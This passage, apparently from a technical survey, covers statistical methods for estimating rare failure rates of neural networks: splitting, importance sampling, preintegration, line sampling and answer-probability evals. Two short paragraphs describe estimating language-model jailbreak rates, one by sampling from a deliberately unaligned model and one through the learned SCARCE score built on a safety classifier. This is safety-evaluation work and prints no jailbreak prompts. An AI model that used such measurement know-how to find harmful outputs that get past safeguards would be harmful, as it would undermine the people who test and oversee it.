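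In a final experiment, Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used splitting to measure its failure rate on 50 images during training. Failures became rarer under noise of up to 0.2, but under noise of up to 0.3 they began to increase again after about 20 passes through the training data. Testing only at the training noise level of 0.1 would not have revealed this increase.

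### A pass/fail test with two samples

Splitting as described so far gives an estimate without a guarantee. A result of zero means that the running estimate fell below P_min, but it does not give a confidence limit on the true rate. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) provides a guarantee for the narrower question of whether p is below a critical rate p_c.

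They use a variant of splitting called the Last Particle algorithm. At each step, it removes only the sample with the lowest score, and that score becomes the new level. It copies one of the remaining N − 1 samples and moves the copy t times, rejecting any move that falls below the level. For Gaussian noise the move has a simple form. If u is the current noise vector in standard deviations and n is a fresh draw of the same noise, the proposal is

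u′ = (u + a·n)/√(1 + a²)

where a controls the step size. Dividing by the square root keeps the overall distribution of u unchanged, so the only check needed is on the score. For other kinds of noise, the algorithm moves a Gaussian vector and transforms it into the required distribution before running the model.

Each removal leaves a fraction 1 − 1/N of the probability above the level, so if a failure appears after k removals, the estimate of p is (1 − 1/N)^k. The test relies on a theorem by Guyader and colleagues. With ideal moves, the number of removals before the level passes zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), whatever the shape of the network or the dimension of the input. The tester can therefore calculate in advance how many removals m a model with a failure rate of p_c would survive with probability of only α. If the level is still below zero after m removals,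 the model passes. A good approximation is

m ≈ ¼ (z + √(z² + 4N ln(1/p_c)))²

where z is 2.33 for α = 1%. This guarantee holds for any N, and the usual choice is N = 2. For p_c = 10^(−10) and α = 1%, the exact calculation gives 64 removals. With 40 moves each, that is about 2,600 runs of the model. Direct sampling needs 46 billion clean runs to support the same conclusion.

Tit and colleagues report a saving of four orders of magnitude over Webb and colleagues' setup. Much of it comes from producing only a verdict, which is easier than estimating the failure rate. With N = 2, every removal halves the estimate. For a true rate of one in a million, the expected number of removals is 28 with a standard deviation of about 5, so a run one standard deviation off gives an estimate nearly 40 times too high or too low. A useful estimate requires a much larger N and therefore more computation. The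 guarantee assumes that each moved copy is a fresh, independent sample, which is true only in the limit of many moves.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with formal verification on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They checked five properties per network, giving 225 cases. With p_c at 10^(−50), the test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe and nine of the 112 that it rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute these nine passes to failure regions with a probability below 10^(−50), and repeating the test ten times gave the same decisions. The test also reached a decision on the six cases that the verifier did not settle.

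The MNIST experiments used p_c = 10^(−35) and compared the test with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that can prove robustness, but not for every robust image.

| Largest pixel change | Images DeepPoly proves robust | Images that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The share of images with no failing perturbation lies between the two columns. At 0.1 the columns differ by 63 percentage points. It is unclear from the table how much of that gap comes from images that DeepPoly could not certify even though they have no failing perturbation, and how much comes from failures too rare to turn up under random noise.

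The test also works on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with inputs of about 150,000 numbers. With p_c at 10^(−15) and noise of up to 0.02, the network ResNet50 passed on 81 of 100 correctly classified images, and the smaller MobileNet passed on 71. Testing each image took about 1,000 to 1,500 runs and 14 to 34 seconds.

In his lecture slides *Security of AI/ML*, Furon (2024) asks whether such results matter. ImageNet classifiers mislabel about 20% of photographs without added noise, so a failure rate of 10^(−15) around a correctly labeled photograph makes no noticeable difference to the errors users see. He also says the test doesn't show how to improve the network.

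### Using gradients to move samples

Both algorithms take random steps without knowing which directions raise the score. In 784 dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length in any given direction, so most of the movement is in directions that do not change the score. With a neural network, backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can also compute the score's gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. Furon estimates that this takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run.

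Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) built an estimator for neural networks around these gradients in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. Their earlier paper and that of Webb and colleagues had both suggested Langevin Monte Carlo and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as possible improvements to the moves. Langevin Monte Carlo adds a push along the gradient to each random step. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the sample a random velocity, then moves it for several steps and changes that velocity using the gradient at each one. Both keep an accept-or-reject rule, so the gradient speeds up the search without changing the distribution that the samples represent.

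The hard cutoff at each level has no useful gradient, for the same reason the failure indicator has none, so gradient-based methods commonly replace the cutoff with a smooth preference for high scores and sharpen that preference in stages. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) uses gradients to move a whole set of samples through these stages. Its transformations are reversible, so it can track the density of the moved samples and correct for the change with importance weights.

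### Importance sampling from the nearest failure point

Importance sampling dispenses with the stages. Let r(x) be the density of a second distribution, the proposal, that produces failures often. Multiplying and dividing by r inside the integral for p leaves it unchanged:

p = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] (q(x)/r(x)) r(x) dx

The tester draws N samples from the proposal r, weights each by q(x)/r(x), adds up the weights of the failures, and divides by N. A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely counts for 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average for any r that can produce every possible failure, but its variance depends heavily on r. Gao and Karniadakis (2026) note in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* that the ideal proposal is the original distribution q restricted to failures. Every sample would then have the same weight,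 the failure probability p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Testers can't use this proposal directly because its formula contains p, which they are trying to estimate.

For Gaussian noise, the usual substitute is to keep the same noise but center it on the nearest failure point. In the worked example that point is 3w, and the weight of a sample u is

q(u)/r(u) = exp(−3 w·u + 4.5)

About half the samples now fail. A sample exactly on the boundary, where w·u = 3, has a weight of exp(−4.5), or 0.011, and samples farther out have smaller weights. The squared relative error is 3.4/N, so reaching a 10% relative error takes about 340 runs instead of 74,000. With the boundary at 4.75 standard deviations, it takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million. Splitting would need 32,000 for the same accuracy, even without counting the moves.

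The advantage depends on choosing the right center. Suppose the search stops at a failing point on the same boundary, but 4 standard deviations away instead of 3. The point is still 3 standard deviations away along w, but it is also 2.6 standard deviations to the side. That sideways shift multiplies the average squared weight by e^7, or about 1,100. Reaching a 10% error now takes 480,000 runs, over six times as many as direct sampling needs.

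### Several failure regions need several centers

Using a single center can also produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. Adding a second boundary 3 standard deviations away on the opposite side doubles the failure rate in the example to 0.0027. If the proposal is centered at 3w, a sample reaches the far region only about once in a billion draws, and its weight is then more than 700,000. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because of those rare draws. In any realistic run, the tester sees none of them and reports 0.00135, half the true rate, with a small calculated error.

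The remedy is to draw from a mixture of Gaussians with a center in each important region. Dominating points make this precise. Measured in noise standard deviations from the unperturbed input, a set of failing points a_1, …, a_k dominates the failure region if every failing u satisfies

a_i · (u − a_i) ≥ 0 for at least one i

Each inequality describes the region beyond a flat boundary that passes through a_i, perpendicular to the line from the unperturbed input to a_i. If the mixture uses center a_i with probability π_i, any failing sample beyond that boundary has a weight of at most exp(−|a_i|²/2)/π_i, so no failure can have an enormous weight. In the two-sided example, using 3w and −3w with equal probability caps the weights at 0.022, and 340 runs again give a 10% error.

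To find the dominating points, a tester locates the nearest failure, rules out everything beyond the flat boundary through it, and repeats the search in what remains until no failures are left. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues) uses mixed-integer programming for each search, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. This suits networks made of ReLU units, which are either on or off and behave linearly in each state. A completed search covers the whole failure region, but the search is essentially a formal verification problem, so it becomes slow on large networks. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) first learns an approximate failure region, which extends dominating points to systems whose internals are hidden.

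The number of points can become unmanageable, since a model that fails everywhere outside a ball needs infinitely many. But distant points may not matter in practice. If one failure region begins at 3 standard deviations and another at 5, the second accounts for only 0.02% of failures. More generally, using only the most important points can give an accurate estimate with high probability, even when the theoretical variance is large, according to the paper on over-conservative efficiency criteria that was the source of the MNIST example in the discussion of direct sampling.

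A precaution that takes less work is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to rigorously bound the failure rate of a control system. If the share is one tenth, r(x) is never less than q(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from an overlooked region but does little to find it. In the two-sided example with a single steered center, only 100 of 1,000 samples come from the original noise, and there is an 87% chance that none of those 100 lands in the far region.

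### Finding the center with an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a network fail. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, this change gives the nearest failure point. Furon describes an attack called Boundary Projection, whose second stage is inspired by an algorithm that structural engineers use to compute the reliability index.

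Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to guide the proposal distribution. They compare their method with first- and second-order reliability estimates and an adaptive form of importance sampling, and report accurate failure rates for various models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The first-order estimate, Φ(−β), uses the same point but treats the boundary as flat. The second-order reliability method corrects for curvature. In a common version, κ_i is the curvature of the boundary in each of the d − 1 directions along it, positive where it bends away from the unperturbed input:

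p ≈ Φ(−β) × Π_i (1 + βκ_i)^(−1/2)

Small curvatures add up in high dimensions. With β = 3 and a curvature of only 0.001 in each of 783 directions, the correction factor is 0.31, so the flat approximation overestimates the failure rate by a factor of more than three. Calculating the curvatures takes a lot of computation, and the formula still describes the boundary only near one point. Importance sampling uses that point only to decide where to sample, then runs the real network on each sample, so a curved boundary makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

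Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method depends on how effective the attack is and can't handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. The 2021 splitting test did run on ImageNet, but it checks whether the failure rate is above or below a threshold instead of estimating the rate precisely.

Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension, and *RADIUM* (2024), a method for finding and repairing robot failures, makes the same objection. It scales poorly because the weights multiply across coordinates. If a proposal widens the noise by 10% in each of 784 coordinates, the average squared weight rises about 160,000-fold. Shifting the center without changing the width avoids this, because the weights then depend on the noise in only one direction. Proposals that also adjust the width or shape of the noise in every direction need thousands of small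 adjustments to be almost exactly right.

### Learned proposals and learned scores

Much of the recent work replaces hand-chosen centers with proposals that adapt to the results. The usual starting point is the cross-entropy method, which draws samples, gives more weight to those closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. Neural networks can help design the proposal. The Deep Importance Sampling framework in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) used one to cut the number of samples needed to evaluate an autonomous vehicle by a factor of 43.

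Adaptation makes it harder to cover several failure regions, because a region that the early samples miss has no influence on the next proposal. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this in a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, the third of which is easy to miss as failures become rarer. Its method uses distributions with heavier tails, which send more samples far from the current centers. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines adaptive importance sampling with the nested levels of splitting. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds the proposal from several neural networks that repel one another to avoid settling on the same region. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) is also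 designed to keep samples in every important region.

These methods come from engineering, and their test problems often have far fewer dimensions than an image. Gao and Karniadakis tested their method on problems with up to 100 dimensions. The method replaces most runs of a slow simulation with a fast approximation, which it refines only where the current proposal places its samples. Its accuracy was comparable to that of running the full simulation every time. An MNIST image has nearly eight times as many dimensions as their largest problem, but a small classifier runs so quickly that approximating it would save little time.

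Language models need a different kind of proposal, since the random outcome is a string of tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) draws replies from a modified model that produces harmful output more often, then reweights them to the original model. Both models assign a probability to every token, so the weight is easy to compute. For each token, divide the original probability by the modified one, then multiply these ratios together. Small differences compound over a long reply. If the two models differ by 5% on each token, always in the same direction, a 200-token reply has a weight of about 17,000 or 1/17,000. The paper therefore aims to make every kind of harmful reply more likely by a similar factor. If the modified model rarely produces some replies that the original sometimes gives, their weights become huge and the estimate can become unreliable, even when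 harmful replies are common in the sample.

Splitting needs no proposal, but it does need a score, and there is no obvious score for jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules). *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from passing and failing cases. It represents each case by a vector of numbers from inside a neural network, then scores new cases by how close their vectors are to those of the failures. On MNIST, where direct sampling supplied the true failure rates, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of splitting with a conventional score.

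For language models, they estimate the chance of a jailbreak in a population of users of whom a fraction η are attackers. The vectors come from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Because a high score does not always mean a jailbreak, they use splitting to estimate the probability of a high score, P(A), and convert it with labeled data:

P(jailbreak) = P(A) × precision/recall

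Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. However, the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates may differ from the true values by more than 2.6%. The method also requires labeled failures to start, so a tester cannot use it on a new model with no known failures.

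Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops early. With 95% confidence, the running estimate never exceeds 20 times the probability of reaching the current level, provided that each level's estimate is not too high on average. This limits overestimation of the failure rate, but a safety case needs an upper bound on the true rate, which the guarantee does not provide. If the estimate is one in a million, the true rate could still be much higher.

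## Integrating out a variable so that each sample gives a probability

Splitting and importance sampling put more samples in or near the failure region, but each run of the model still tests a single point. With conditioning, the tester fixes some of the random variables and calculates the probability of failure over the rest, so each sample gives a probability such as 0.0012 instead of a 0 or a 1. Statisticians have long called this conditional Monte Carlo.

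### Why conditioning cannot raise the variance

Let Y be the variables that the tester fixes, and let g(Y) = P(fail | Y) be the probability of failure once they are fixed. The failure rate is the average of g:

p = E[P(fail | Y)]

Averaging g(Y) over random draws of Y gives an unbiased estimate of p, because a tester can average in two stages, first over the remaining variables and then over Y.

The formula that split a language model's results into variation between and within questions, known as the law of total variance, also applies here:

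p(1 − p) = Var(g(Y)) + E[g(Y)(1 − g(Y))]

The left side is the variance of one direct sample, and Var(g(Y)) is the variance of one conditioned sample. The last term can't be negative, so a conditioned sample never has a higher variance than a direct one. The two variances are equal only if Y determines whether the model fails. If g(Y) is the same for every Y, a single conditioned sample gives the exact answer.

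The guarantee applies per sample, but computing g(Y) may take many runs of the model, so conditioning can still need more total compute than direct sampling to reach the same accuracy.

### Integrating along a line

Preintegration conditions on all variables but one. With Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, that one variable doesn't have to be the noise on a single pixel. It can be the noise along any direction, a freedom that Liu and Owen (2022), in *Pre-integration via active subspaces*, use to choose the direction from the function itself. For a failure rate, the procedure is:

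1. Choose a direction, a vector v of length 1.
2. Draw a noise vector u and remove its component along v, leaving y = u − (v·u)v.
3. Run the model at points y + tv along the line through y, and find the values of t where the score crosses zero.
4. Add up the normal probability of the failing stretches. A stretch from t = a to t = b contributes Φ(b) − Φ(a).
5. Repeat with new noise vectors and average the results.

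Step 4 works because t has a standard normal distribution and is independent of y. If the score crosses zero once, at t = ξ, and the model fails for all t > ξ, the probability of failure along the line is Φ(−ξ).

In the earlier example with a flat boundary 3 standard deviations away, every line along w crosses at t = 3 and returns Φ(−3), so one line is enough. A curved boundary gives a more useful test. Take two standard normal variables, u₁ and u₂, and let the model fail when

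u₁ > 3 + 0.1u₂²

The nearest failure point is still 3 standard deviations away, but the boundary now bends away from the unperturbed input. Integrating out u₁ leaves only u₂ to sample. If u₂ = z, the line crosses the boundary at 3 + 0.1z² and returns Φ(−3 − 0.1z²):

| Sampled z | Crossing point | Probability returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.00135 |
| 1 or −1 | 3.1 | 0.00097 |
| 2 or −2 | 3.4 | 0.00034 |
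| 3 or −3 | 3.9 | 0.00005 |

Averaging over the normal distribution of z gives p = 0.00104. The probabilities from individual lines have a standard deviation of 0.00032, or 31% of p, so 10 lines reduce the relative error to 10%. Direct sampling needs about 96,000 runs for the same error. If the boundary moves out to 4.75 standard deviations, the number of lines rises only to 16, while direct sampling needs about 140 million runs.

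### What each line costs

Each line takes more than one run. In this example the score is linear in u₁, so two runs per line locate the crossing exactly, and the whole estimate takes 20 runs. If the score's shape is unknown but it has one crossing, the tester can use bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the crossing. Starting from the interval between 0 and 8, ten halvings locate the crossing to within 0.004, and an error of that size changes Φ(−3) by about 1%. Including the two endpoints, bisection takes 12 runs per line and 120 in total.

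If the line might cross the boundary more than once, the tester has to scan it first. Checking every half standard deviation from −6 to 6 takes 25 runs, and refining one crossing takes about seven more, which makes about 32 runs per line and 320 in total. That is still 300 times fewer than direct sampling. But importance sampling centered on the nearest failure point needs only about 390 runs here, so the scan removes most of the advantage over that method.

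Much of the research on preintegration comes from finance, where the jump lies at the price at which an option starts to pay. *Numerical smoothing and hierarchical approximations for efficient option pricing and density estimation* (Bayer, Ben Hammouda and Tempone, 2020) uses Newton's method to find the crossing, choosing each new guess from the function's slope. Liu and Owen also used Newton's method and estimated that preintegration raised the computing time for six financial quantities roughly 12- to 16-fold. In large samples, the gain in accuracy outweighed the extra computing time, except when they integrated out a variable that had little effect on the result.

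### A gradient from every line

Conditioning also repairs the missing gradient. Let θ be one of the model's weights. A small change in θ moves the crossing point, and that changes the probability the line returns. For a line with one crossing, at ξ, and failures beyond it, the derivative is

φ(ξ) × (∂s/∂θ)/(∂s/∂t)

where φ is the standard normal density and both derivatives of the score are taken at the crossing. Averaging over lines gives an estimate of the gradient of p that, unlike one from a smooth approximation to the indicator, is unbiased under mild conditions.

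Gilbert, Kuo and Srikumar (2024) use a closely related formula in *Density estimation for elliptic PDE with random input by preintegration* to estimate the probability density of a physical quantity that depends on random inputs. This density is the rate at which a probability like p changes as the threshold moves.

The denominator in the formula is the slope of the score along the line. If the line is tangent to the boundary, this slope is zero and the derivative diverges.

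### When the result is smooth

Grazing lines also determine whether preintegration removes the jump completely. The standard condition is monotonicity, which requires the score to keep rising along the chosen direction for all values of the other variables. Each line then crosses the boundary at most once, and the crossing point moves smoothly as the other variables change.

Gilbert, Kuo and Sloan (2021), in *Preintegration is not smoothing when monotonicity fails*, asked whether the condition is really necessary, and showed that it essentially is. Their simplest example is a function of two normal variables that is positive above a parabola:

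s(y₁, y₂) = y₂ − y₁²

Along y₂ the function always increases. Integrating out y₂ gives 1 − Φ(y₁²), which is smooth everywhere. Along y₁ it rises and then falls. A line at a fixed negative y₂ misses the region entirely, while a line at a positive y₂ passes through it between −√y₂ and √y₂. Integrating out y₁ therefore gives

0 for y₂ ≤ 0, and 2Φ(√y₂) − 1 for y₂ > 0

Just above zero this grows like 0.8√y₂, so its slope is infinite at y₂ = 0. Integration has replaced the jump with a singularity. Gilbert and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the function's derivatives, the same square-root behavior appears in any number of dimensions wherever a line touches a curved boundary without crossing it. Two boundaries that cross in an X can instead leave a kink, and a boundary shaped like a cubic curve can leave a cube-root singularity.

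The curved boundary in the worked example is the same parabola, shifted and stretched. If the tester integrates out u₂ instead of u₁, every sample with u₁ below 3 returns zero. This happens 99.87% of the time, and reaching a 10% relative error takes about 80,000 lines instead of 10. The estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is still lower than direct sampling's, as the law of total variance guarantees, but only by about a sixth.

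Smoothness matters little when the tester samples lines at random, because the error depends only on the variance. It matters much more for quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which can lose nearly all its advantage in high dimensions when the function has jumps. Gilbert, Kuo and Sloan (2022), in *Analysis of preintegration followed by quasi-Monte Carlo integration for distribution functions*, prove that after preintegration the error can shrink at a rate of nearly N^(−1), where N is the number of points, provided that monotonicity and several technical conditions hold. At that rate, halving the error takes about twice as many points.

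One of those conditions is that every random variable ranges over the whole real line, as Gaussian noise does. This excludes the common kind of test that uses uniform noise, which has hard limits. Suppose two pixels each receive uniform noise between 0 and 1, and the model fails when the sum exceeds 1.5. Integrating out one pixel gives a failure probability that is zero when the other is below 0.5 and rises in a straight line above that, so a kink remains even though the sum increases steadily in both variables. For variables with hard limits, the tester may in general have to integrate out half of them to get the required smoothness. Rewriting the uniform noise as a function of Gaussian noise doesn't remove the kink. The reduction in variance, however, applies to any noise distribution.

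### Choosing the direction

A direction can satisfy the monotonicity condition and still be a poor choice. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Importance sampling and active subspace in quasi-Monte Carlo*, show that the variance removed by preintegration equals the Sobol' upper index of the integrated variable. This index is a standard measure of how much of the variance involves that variable, alone or in combination with others. The best direction therefore has the largest index. Bayer and colleagues describe the same optimum but consider it hard to compute, so they choose a direction based on the structure of each problem.

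The flat-boundary example shows how quickly a poor direction erodes the gain. Let the chosen direction v make an angle with w, the direction of the nearest failure point:

| Angle between v and w | Lines for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 (exact) |
| 8° | 23 |
| 26° | 480 |
| 60° | 16,000 |
| 88°, typical of a random direction in 784 dimensions | 69,000 |

Direct sampling needs 74,000 runs. At 60°, the number of samples falls by a factor of less than five, so a tester who uses ten runs on each line needs more runs in total than one who just counts failures.

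Liu and Owen choose the direction with an active subspace, the set of directions along which a function changes most on average. They compute the gradient ∇f of the function at a sample of points and average the products of its components in a matrix:

C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

The eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue is the direction with the greatest mean squared slope. A single set of gradients is enough to compare all directions, whereas estimating the Sobol' index would take a new set of runs for each direction. The mean squared slope along a direction is an upper bound on its Sobol' index, so the method maximizes this bound rather than the index itself.

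The active subspace can miss the variable that contributes most of the variance. In Liu and Owen's example, f = sin(10⁶x₁) + 100x₂, the active subspace method selects x₁ because f has very steep slopes in that variable. But x₁ changes the value of f only slightly, and nearly all the variance comes from x₂.

In their tests, which priced options that depend on average share prices over 50 dates, 128 gradient estimates were enough. When the price was simulated step by step in the usual way, the active-subspace direction gave the most accurate results for five of six quantities and tied for the best on the sixth. Integrating out the first variable of that simulation barely helped. *Conditional Quasi-Monte Carlo with Constrained Active Subspaces* (Liu, 2022) also requires the integral along the chosen direction to be easy to compute, and searches only the directions that meet this requirement.

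This approach is hard to apply to failure rates because the gradient of the failure indicator is zero almost everywhere, which makes the estimated matrix C zero too. Yu and Wang encountered a milder version of this problem with options that rarely pay out. When every sampled payoff is zero, all the gradients are zero and the matrix contains no information. They therefore apply importance sampling first, so that enough samples have a positive payoff, and then find the active subspace and preintegrate.

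Importance sampling alone would not help with a pass/fail result, because its gradient is zero inside the failure region too. A tester could instead use the gradients of the score, ideally at points near the failure boundary, since the direction that changes the score most near the clean input may differ from the one that matters at the boundary. *Surrogate Active Subspaces* offers a more principled method.

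*Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (2023) extends the definition of active subspaces to functions with jumps and weights each squared jump by the probability density where it occurs. Every jump in a failure indicator has size 1, so the parts of the boundary closest to the unperturbed input, where the density is highest, count most.

### Line sampling and directional sampling

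Structural engineers use the same idea and call it line sampling. They take v to be the direction of the nearest failure point, draw lines parallel to it, find the position ξ where each line enters the failure region, and average the values of Φ(−ξ). The first-order estimate Φ(−β) uses only the line through the unperturbed input. The additional lines account for the curvature of the boundary.

This can work very well in high dimensions. In the earlier example, the boundary is at 3 standard deviations and has a curvature of 0.001 in each of 783 other directions. A random line crosses it at 3 plus 0.0005 times the sum of 783 squared normal variables. That sum is nearly always close to 783, so almost every line crosses near 3.39 and gives a probability of about 0.00035. One line gives the failure rate to within about 7%, while direct sampling would need nearly 290,000 runs for a 10% error. The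 first-order estimate is 0.00135, and the second-order formula gives 0.00042, which is about 20% too high.

Line sampling can still miss a separate failure region. Suppose a second flat boundary lies 3 standard deviations away in a direction at right angles to w. Each line along w is then either entirely inside the second region or entirely outside it, so line sampling is no better than direct sampling at finding that region. Ten lines have a 99% chance of missing it, in which case they all return 0.00135, half the true rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 18,500 lines. If the second boundary is instead on the opposite side from the first, every line crosses both boundaries and returns the correct total, as long as the tester searches in both directions.

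Directional sampling draws lines from the unperturbed input in random directions. For each direction, the tester finds the distance at which failures begin and uses the chi-squared distribution to compute the probability that a noise vector is at least that long. If the model fails everywhere outside a ball centered on that input, one direction gives the exact answer. The method helps much less when the boundary is flat and the input has many dimensions. In 784 dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have a length between 26 and 30 standard deviations, so the direction alone almost determines whether the model fails. In the flat-boundary example, directional sampling removes only about 14% of the variance.

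### Failures defined by an average

Some failure definitions require a second layer of sampling. For example, a tester might call an operating condition unsafe if the system's average error under it exceeds a limit. Each condition then needs many runs to decide whether it counts as a failure. Banks face the same problem when they estimate the probability of a large loss, since the value of a portfolio in each scenario is an average over simulations.

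Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces computation by evaluating many scenarios with few inner runs, then using progressively fewer scenarios to estimate the corrections from adding more inner runs. These corrections are noisy because the outcome jumps between pass and fail at the limit. With m inner runs, the error in each average is about m^(−1/2), so adding runs can flip the outcome of a scenario within about that distance of the limit. The correction is therefore usually 0 but occasionally 1 or −1, and its variance shrinks only like m^(−1/2).

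In *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, Xu and Wang (2026) integrate out one of the variables that define the scenario. A small error in the average then slightly moves the point where the average crosses the limit, instead of flipping the result, and the variance of the corrections shrinks like 1/m. Halving the final error takes eight times as much computation with ordinary nested sampling, 5.7 times as much with standard multilevel sampling, and slightly more than four times as much with preintegration. Earlier researchers had matched the preintegration rate under certain conditions by concentrating inner runs on scenarios near the limit. Xu and Wang's method requires the average to increase steadily with the variable they integrate out.

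### Applying the method to trained networks

No published study appears to use preintegration or line sampling to estimate the failure rate of a trained classifier. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) has a similar goal but instead uses random samples to find a level that the classifier's margin exceeds with high probability. The number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the size of the network. The rest of this discussion applies the general theory to networks and isn't supported by experiments.

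In a network made of ReLU units, the logits and the score along any line consist of straight segments joined at the points where units switch on or off. Two values of the score on a segment determine exactly where it crosses zero, so a program could follow the line from one switch to the next and find every failing stretch without error. The main obstacle is that a large network may have a great many segments along one line. Networks with smooth activation functions, including most language models, do not have these straight segments.

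A tester who doesn't trace every segment has to scan the line at intervals, and may miss a short failing stretch. A stretch from 3.0 to 3.1 standard deviations has a probability of 0.00038, over a quarter of the probability of everything beyond 3. Missing it biases the estimate downward, and testing more lines does not correct the bias. One remedy is to divide the line into slices, test one random point in each, drawn from the normal distribution restricted to that slice, and add up the probabilities of the slices whose points fail. This gives an unbiased estimate for the line however many times it crosses the boundary, but adds some variance.

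Whether one direction accounts for enough of the variance is harder to judge. An adversarial attack can find the direction of the nearest failure point, and some evidence suggests that the boundary around that point is fairly flat. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives noise robustness from the distance to the boundary for classifiers whose boundaries are locally close to flat, and reports that state-of-the-art networks at the time had such boundaries. If the boundary is flat, lines in the direction of the nearest failure point would all give similar values.

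Evidence from inside a network is less encouraging. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports active subspaces for the intermediate layers of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In layers with up to tens of thousands of neurons, a few dozen directions accounted for 95% of the mean squared gradient, but preintegration uses only one. If the direction that mattered varied evenly over 30 dimensions, a fixed line would typically be about 80° away from it, where the gain is small. However, Cui and colleagues measured the training loss over a whole dataset, and noise around a single image may involve fewer directions.

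Quasi-Monte Carlo may also not reach its faster rate on images. Evenly spread points work best when a few variables matter much more than the others. *High probability derivative bounds for random tanh neural networks on a hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) bounds the derivatives that control the quasi-Monte Carlo error for networks with random weights. These bounds do not decrease from one input coordinate to the next, so they can't guarantee an error independent of the number of inputs. The result covers only untrained networks, and trained ones may behave differently.

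### Using a language model's answer probabilities

Conditioning is much easier for a language model that answers in one token. The model computes a probability for every possible token and then draws one at random. A tester can use these probabilities to get the probability of a wrong answer, instead of recording a 0 or 1 for the drawn answer. This probability is g(Y), where Y is the question and the random draw has been integrated out. Calculating it takes one run, with no line to search.

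Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of a correct answer instead of a sampled result whenever the probabilities are available. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions. The total variance of a sampled result is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the random draw. Using the probabilities removes the variance from the random draw, which is two-thirds of the total. Sampling each question twice removes one-third of the total variance, four times removes half, and six times removes five-ninths, so repeated sampling approaches the two-thirds reduction but never reaches it.

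The saving can be much greater for rare failures. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer averages one in 1,000 and its standard deviation across questions is also one in 1,000. Estimating the average to within 10% takes about 100,000 sampled answers, one per question. If the tester reads the probabilities instead, it takes only 100 questions. But if the model always fails on one question in 1,000 and never on the others, the probabilities are all 0 or 1, and reading them doesn't reduce the number of questions needed.

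Setting the temperature to zero also removes the random draw, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. In the uniform example, the model would always answer a question correctly if its chance of doing so had been above 50%, and always incorrectly otherwise. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the chances range uniformly from 1/3 to 1, the true average is 2/3, but the score at temperature zero is 3/4.

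A model may express the same answer with several different tokens, such as "8" and "eight", so the tester has to add up their probabilities. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) makes the related point that a language model outputs a distribution over its vocabulary, not the probability that a continuation is valid. The probabilities must also reflect how the deployed system chooses tokens. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so a wrong answer with a raw probability of one in a million may never appear.

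The reported probabilities can vary even when the prompt is fixed. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes repeated requests to score the quality of the same piece of research. In one run, scores of 3 and 4 had probabilities of 90% and 10%, and in another they had probabilities of 82% and 18%. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation, which is already much smaller than the variation between sampled scores.

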